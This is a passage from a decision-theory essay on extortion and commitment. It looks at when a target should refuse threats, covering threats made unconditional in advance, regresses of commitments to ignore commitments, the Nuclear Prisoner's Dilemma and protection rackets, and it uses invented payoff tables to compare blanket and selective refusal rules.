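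A threatener can also hand the threat to someone who would gain by carrying it out. In the third season of the TV series *24*, the president's ex-wife has evidence of a cover-up that would ruin them both. She can't credibly threaten to reveal it herself, because she would suffer more than he would. She sells it to his election rival, who tells the president to withdraw from the race. The rival would gain by publishing the evidence if the president refused, so his demand is unresponsive. But publication would still ruin the ex-wife, so she has a reason to sell only if she expects the president to give in. The history test therefore catches the sale.

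A threatener who rewrites her own goals is harder to deal with. Suppose Alice alters herself so that she enjoys pressing her button. She is then no longer making a threat that Bob should refuse under the payoff, policy and expectation tests, but she still is under the history test if she made the change to get paid. Whether refusal would have deterred her depends on how she judged the change beforehand. If she cared only about money, she would have foreseen losing $500 each time someone refused. If she also counted the pleasure she would later take in pressing the button, the prospect of refusal may not have deterred her.

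In the last case, a gang's habits or a program's settings may spread without anyone planning it, because they brought in more money. With Bob's stakes, a habit of threatening everybody is profitable if more than a third of targets yield, so it spreads above that level and dies out below it. Under the history test as worded, Bob would pay because nobody expected anyone to yield, and his payment would help the habit spread. To cover such cases, the test has to include any threat that exists because targets yield, whether or not anyone intended it.

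### How far back to look

This wider version covers too much. Animals presumably make threat displays because rivals backed down from ancestors that made them, but hikers had little influence on how bears evolved, and a hiker who stands her ground against a bear will not change it. A past step should count only if the behaviour of targets like Bob could have influenced it, as last year's ransom payments may well have influenced a gang's decision to automate its threats.

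The threatener may have completed the step before Bob receives the threat. An engineer who finished a device years ago may have built it because he correctly predicted that people like Bob would pay, just as the researcher in Retro Blackmail uses an old copy of the agent's code to predict its response. If the engineer could not have predicted anything about people like Bob, refusing cannot have deterred him, though it may discourage whoever builds the next device.

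If Bob traces the causes of a threat far back, the landlord case becomes a problem. Legislators allow eviction partly because tenants who fear it pay their rent, so even an ordinary demand for rent exists partly because people yield to such demands. The same is true of most laws that rely on punishment. Bob also has to ask, as with Parfit's hitchhiker, whether he would have been better off if nobody had taken the earlier step. A tenant might have no flat if landlords could not enforce leases, whereas a driver would be better off if nobody rolled boulders at her.

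Someone drafting the rule could therefore use this procedure:

1. List the steps that made the threat independent of the target's policy, such as signing a contract, sending a delegate or changing a goal.
2. For each step, ask whether it would have happened if targets like this one had refused, or if whoever took it had expected them to.
3. If it would not have happened, ask whether the target would have been better off without it.
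4. If so, treat the threat as responsive, and refuse it if v is below D/H.

The procedure needs only one failed step. A weapon bought for hunting may have an innocent history, while the program that now controls it does not.

### When nobody can see the history

Bob often sees only the finished commitment, but he can still look for someone who profits if he yields. If Alice turns herself into a rock for one encounter and spends the money afterwards, she was an agent all along. If she sends the rock, Bob should consider her motives. Profit is only a clue, because a tow truck owner profits from boulders that fall naturally, and a careful extortionist can have the money paid to somebody else. A threatener whose only remaining goal is to make Bob pay, and who then shuts itself down, may leave no beneficiary. If nobody sent it, Bob can only treat it as a natural hazard.

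Threateners can also exploit a fixed standard of proof. If Bob refuses whenever he thinks there is more than a 20% chance that someone created the commitment to extract payments, Alice will try to leave just enough evidence of innocence to keep his estimate at 19%. He could prevent this by assuming the worst whenever he is unsure, even about people who have erased their own memories of his policy. But he would then also refuse people who had made honest mistakes, including when paying them would do less harm than refusing. He would do better to make payment gradually less likely as his suspicion grows, so that Alice gains little by lowering his estimate from 21% to 19%.

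### What a conversion is worth

Some invented figures show how reliable the history test has to be. Suppose Alice is an ordinary responsive threatener who can make her threat unconditional for $200. This is a preparation cost, s. The demand is still $1,000 and carrying out the threat still costs her $500. Let q be the chance that Bob catches the conversion and refuses. Converting brings her, on average,

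(1 − q) × $1,000 − q × $500 − $200.

This is positive only if q is below 800/1,500, so Bob has to catch more than about 53% of conversions to make them unprofitable. In general, converting pays if

**q < (D − s) / (D + c).**

The table keeps the demand at $1,000 and varies the two costs.

| Cost of converting (s) | Cost of carrying out the threat (c) | Share of conversions Bob must catch |
|---|---|---|
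| $200 | $500 | More than 53% |
| $50 | $500 | More than 63% |
| $0 | $500 | More than 67% |
| $200 | $50 | More than 76% |
| $50 | $50 | More than 90% |
| $10 | $10 | More than 98% |
| $0 | $0 | All of them |

Bob can manage cheap conversions if the threat is expensive to carry out. If pressing the button cost Alice $500, he would have to catch only two-thirds of conversions, even if converting cost her nothing. The test becomes much harder to rely on when the threat is also cheap to carry out, as many automated threats are.

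Conversions also carry a hidden risk, because someone who can't change her mind can't correct a mistake. Suppose Alice orders an assistant to publish Bob's letters unless he hands over a vase, and a servant then breaks the vase. Bob can't comply, and the assistant publishes the letters anyway. If something like this happens 10% of the time at the original stakes, Bob has to catch only about 48% of conversions.

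Alice can avoid this risk by faking a conversion. Suppose she spends $50 on a convincing story about an unstoppable program. If Bob refuses, she can drop the threat, so refusing a fake does him no harm. But he has to see through more than 95% of such stories to make them unprofitable.

Deterrence depends on the catch rate Alice expects. If Bob catches 70% of conversions but she thinks he catches 40%, she will convert anyway. He could publish his record of past cases, but explaining how he caught people would also help others avoid detection.

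### Commitments to ignore commitments

Bob might announce that he will ignore any commitment that someone made in order to extract money from him. Alice can then commit to ignoring his announcement, and it is not obvious where this ends.

In a hypothetical town, a new mayor has himself unbreakably hypnotised on live video so that he can never give in to blackmail. This deters blackmailers, so every later mayor does the same. Before the next election, the local crime boss has himself hypnotised to blackmail the winner whether or not she is hypnotised, and sends her the video. Hypnosis would now only lock her into the worst outcome, in which he blackmails her and she can't give in. She could have resolved earlier never to open a video from a crime boss, but he could have resolved to blackmail mayors who don't open their videos.

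*The Blackmail Equation* sets out a simple version in which one side always wins. A baron and a countess each lose 100 if he reveals their affair, and she can pay him 10 to keep quiet. He chooses a tactic that specifies what he will do if she pays and if she doesn't. For each of the four possible tactics, he works out how she would respond if she took it as fixed. Revealing the affair only if she refuses brings him 10, and none of the others brings him more than zero. So he blackmails her, however terrible revealing the affair would be for him, because he expects never to do it.

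The baron can exploit the exception only if the countess treats his tactic as something she can't influence. The essay points out that two people cannot both be in the baron's position. A commenter adds that the countess could refuse to pay no matter what he does. Another expects an arms race in which she vows to reveal the affair herself if he blackmails her, and he vows to blackmail her anyway.

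The same difficulty arises if both sides are programs that read each other's code. Suppose Alice's program first runs Bob's to see whether he would pay, and Bob's first runs hers to see whether she would threaten him even if he refused. Each has to wait for the other to finish, so neither ever produces an answer. At least one has to stop simulating the other and act without knowing exactly what it will do.

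With the history test, Bob doesn't have to list every level. He can refuse anyone whose commitment exists because targets yield, including a commitment to ignore his refusals. But Alice can adopt an equally general rule, to threaten everyone regardless of their commitments, and this restores the symmetry that DiGiovanni describes. One objection is that the rules differ in kind, because vowing to blackmail people who never pay is bound to lose money. But Alice's rule applies to everyone, so it loses money overall only if enough targets refuse.

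Commitments that depend on other people's commitments are already possible in digital finance. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, describe an attack on decentralised exchanges, where people trade digital currencies through programs on a shared ledger. (MEV is the profit that miners can make by choosing which transactions to add to the ledger and in what order.) One miner commits to undercutting any other miner who refuses to charge an even higher fee. This lets the attacker charge users a monopoly price. The attack works because the commitment depends on the other miners' strategies, unlike a simple promise to charge a certain fee.

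An outsider can sometimes end the regress. In *The Blackmail Equation*, the countess's brother, an archduke, threatens to shoot the baron if he blackmails her. This works if the archduke can respond to the baron's tactic but the baron cannot respond to the archduke's. Police and courts can have this advantage over extortionists, though victims usually don't.

### Bandits and the word "threat"

A threatener can also exploit the exception by disputing what counts as a threat. Bandits tell some farmers to hand over half their wheat or die. If the bandits would rather kill the farmers and take the wheat than leave with nothing, their demand is not a threat by the payoff test, and the farmers should hand over the half if they can't defend themselves. But any band that hears of this has a reason to seem willing to kill, even if it would ride away after a refusal, and the farmers have a reason to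 insist that every band is bluffing.

Suppose the farmers have 100 sacks of wheat and the bandits demand 50. A strong band would lose the equivalent of 60 sacks in a fight, so it would gain 40 by attacking. A weak band would lose 120 and end up 20 worse off. Both make the same demand, and the farmers have to guess which band they face. Even with the strong band, only part of the demand is unresponsive. It would attack if offered 30, but would do better to accept 41 than to fight. It demands the other nine sacks because it expects the farmers to give in. If they adopt a policy of offering just enough to prevent an attack, the strong band will claim that it would lose only 45 in a fight.

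A simpler rule, to refuse whenever someone credibly says "do this or I will harm you", avoids this argument. Bandits gain nothing by exaggerating their strength to farmers who follow the rule. But under this rule, farmers also die over wheat that a strong band would have taken anyway, and homeowners stop paying their mortgages. Once the drafter exempts mortgages, people have an incentive to make their demands look like mortgages.

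Threateners can also describe a threat as a service. A highwayman who says he will burn a merchant's silk unless he gets half of it is clearly making a threat. A cleverer one says that the next 20 miles are dangerous and offers to keep the merchant safe for a share. If the silk is worth $10,000 and merchants on that road lose their goods 20% of the time, full protection seems to be worth $2,000. But if the highwayman's own friends commit most of the robberies and the risk would be 5% without them, the protection is worth $500. The other $1,500 is extortion, and the merchant may have no way to find out how much of the risk comes from the highwayman's friends.

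### Punishing a rock

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's argument for why a target who can't respond to threats might be safe from them. The argument adds a third option to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Besides cooperating or defecting, either player can press "Nuke", which leaves both with −100. A player could threaten to press it unless his naive opponent cooperates while he defects. He would have no reason to threaten a rock that always defects, since the rock won't respond. Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent can easily behave like a rock, so it should never do worse than one unless it meets someone who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions.

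The post replies that a threatener may have a good reason to nuke rocks. If becoming a rock protected people, all his other victims would do it, so he nukes the occasional rock to convince them that surrendering is still their best option.

Suppose mutual defection gives each player 1 point, and someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Compared with mutual defection, the threatener loses 101 points by nuking a rock and gains 4 from each victim who surrenders, so he comes out ahead if nuking one rock keeps at least 26 victims surrendering. Each victim loses 1 point by surrendering and 101 by being nuked.

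*Blackmail, continued* describes a similar practice, in which an authority offers people deals and occasionally puts someone who refuses on trial and imposes a ridiculous sentence. Announcing a refusal in advance gives no protection, because the authority needs someone to make an example of. The threats would stop if everyone refused, but according to the essay, this can't be expected. The essay adds that with perfect mind reading, everyone would realise that punishing firm refusers should not change how other people behave. The threatener in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma might still gain if the others could turn themselves into rocks and his example discouraged them from doing so.

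The policy test and the history test give opposite answers here. The rock's own policy does not prevent the attack, so the threat is unresponsive under the policy test. But the threatener attacks rocks only because he expects others to surrender, so under the history test the rock should refuse. As with other threats carried out to build a reputation, refusal stops the practice only if enough targets refuse. The history test is therefore most useful to a group that can agree to apply it together, such as a profession, an insurer's customers or the public bodies covered by a ransom ban.

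### Blanket and selective rules under manipulation

If Bob refuses everyone, Alice has no reason to convert, because making her threat unconditional would cost her $200 and then another $500. Bob loses less to threats that really are unresponsive under the selective rule than under a blanket rule of refusal, but only as long as threateners can't profit by converting.

Suppose again that Bob would receive 100 threats if his policy were to yield, and that five of the threateners are unresponsive for reasons unconnected with targets' yielding. The other 95 can convert for $200 each. Because his history test makes mistakes, Bob wrongly refuses one of the five on average.

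| Policy | Bob's loss if he catches 60% of conversions | Bob's loss if he catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Always yield | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Always refuse | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Selective rule without the history test | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Selective rule with the history test | $14,000 | $536,500 |
| The same, paying just under two-thirds of the threats that pass | $26,000 | $26,000 |

Without the history test, all 95 threateners convert and Bob pays everybody. If he applies the test and catches 60% of conversions, they stop converting. If he catches only 50%, each conversion brings Alice an average profit of $50, so all 95 go ahead, and Bob suffers the full harm from about half of them. This small drop in accuracy makes the selective rule more than ten times as expensive as blanket refusal. If 60% and 50% were the only possible catch rates, Bob would need to be more than 93% sure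 of achieving 60% before he preferred the selective rule.

Bob can give himself a margin for error by paying only some of the threats that pass the test. If he pays just under two-thirds of them, conversions are unprofitable as long as he catches at least 30% of them. This costs $12,000 more than the selective rule at its best, but only about half as much as blanket refusal. The approach fails if threats cost less to convert and carry out than he thinks. If both costs were $50 and he caught half of the conversions, a converted threatener would be paid about a third of the time and would need to be paid less than 10% of the time to make a profit. When threats are that cheap, or Bob doesn't know what they cost, blanket refusal is safer.

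People can manipulate a blanket rule as well. Someone who wants to harm Bob can attach a demand to the harm, knowing that he will refuse, and then blame him for what follows, as some of the kidnappers in Jenkins's account did with governments. And if Bob is stubborn enough to leave a losing business just to prove that he can't be pushed around, a rival who knows that he never gives in might demand that he stay. Bob can avoid the second kind of manipulation by giving the demand no weight in either direction, but a blanket rule always leaves him open to the first.

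Whoever drafts the policy can limit both kinds of manipulation by starting from blanket refusal and listing a few exceptions in advance. Good candidates are dangers that would be hard to fake, such as those from a storm or from a lease that both parties signed years before the dispute. A general exception for anyone who seems determined would be much easier to exploit. The narrow list will sometimes make Bob refuse a threat he should have given in to, but Alice can't qualify for an exception merely by giving up control of her button.
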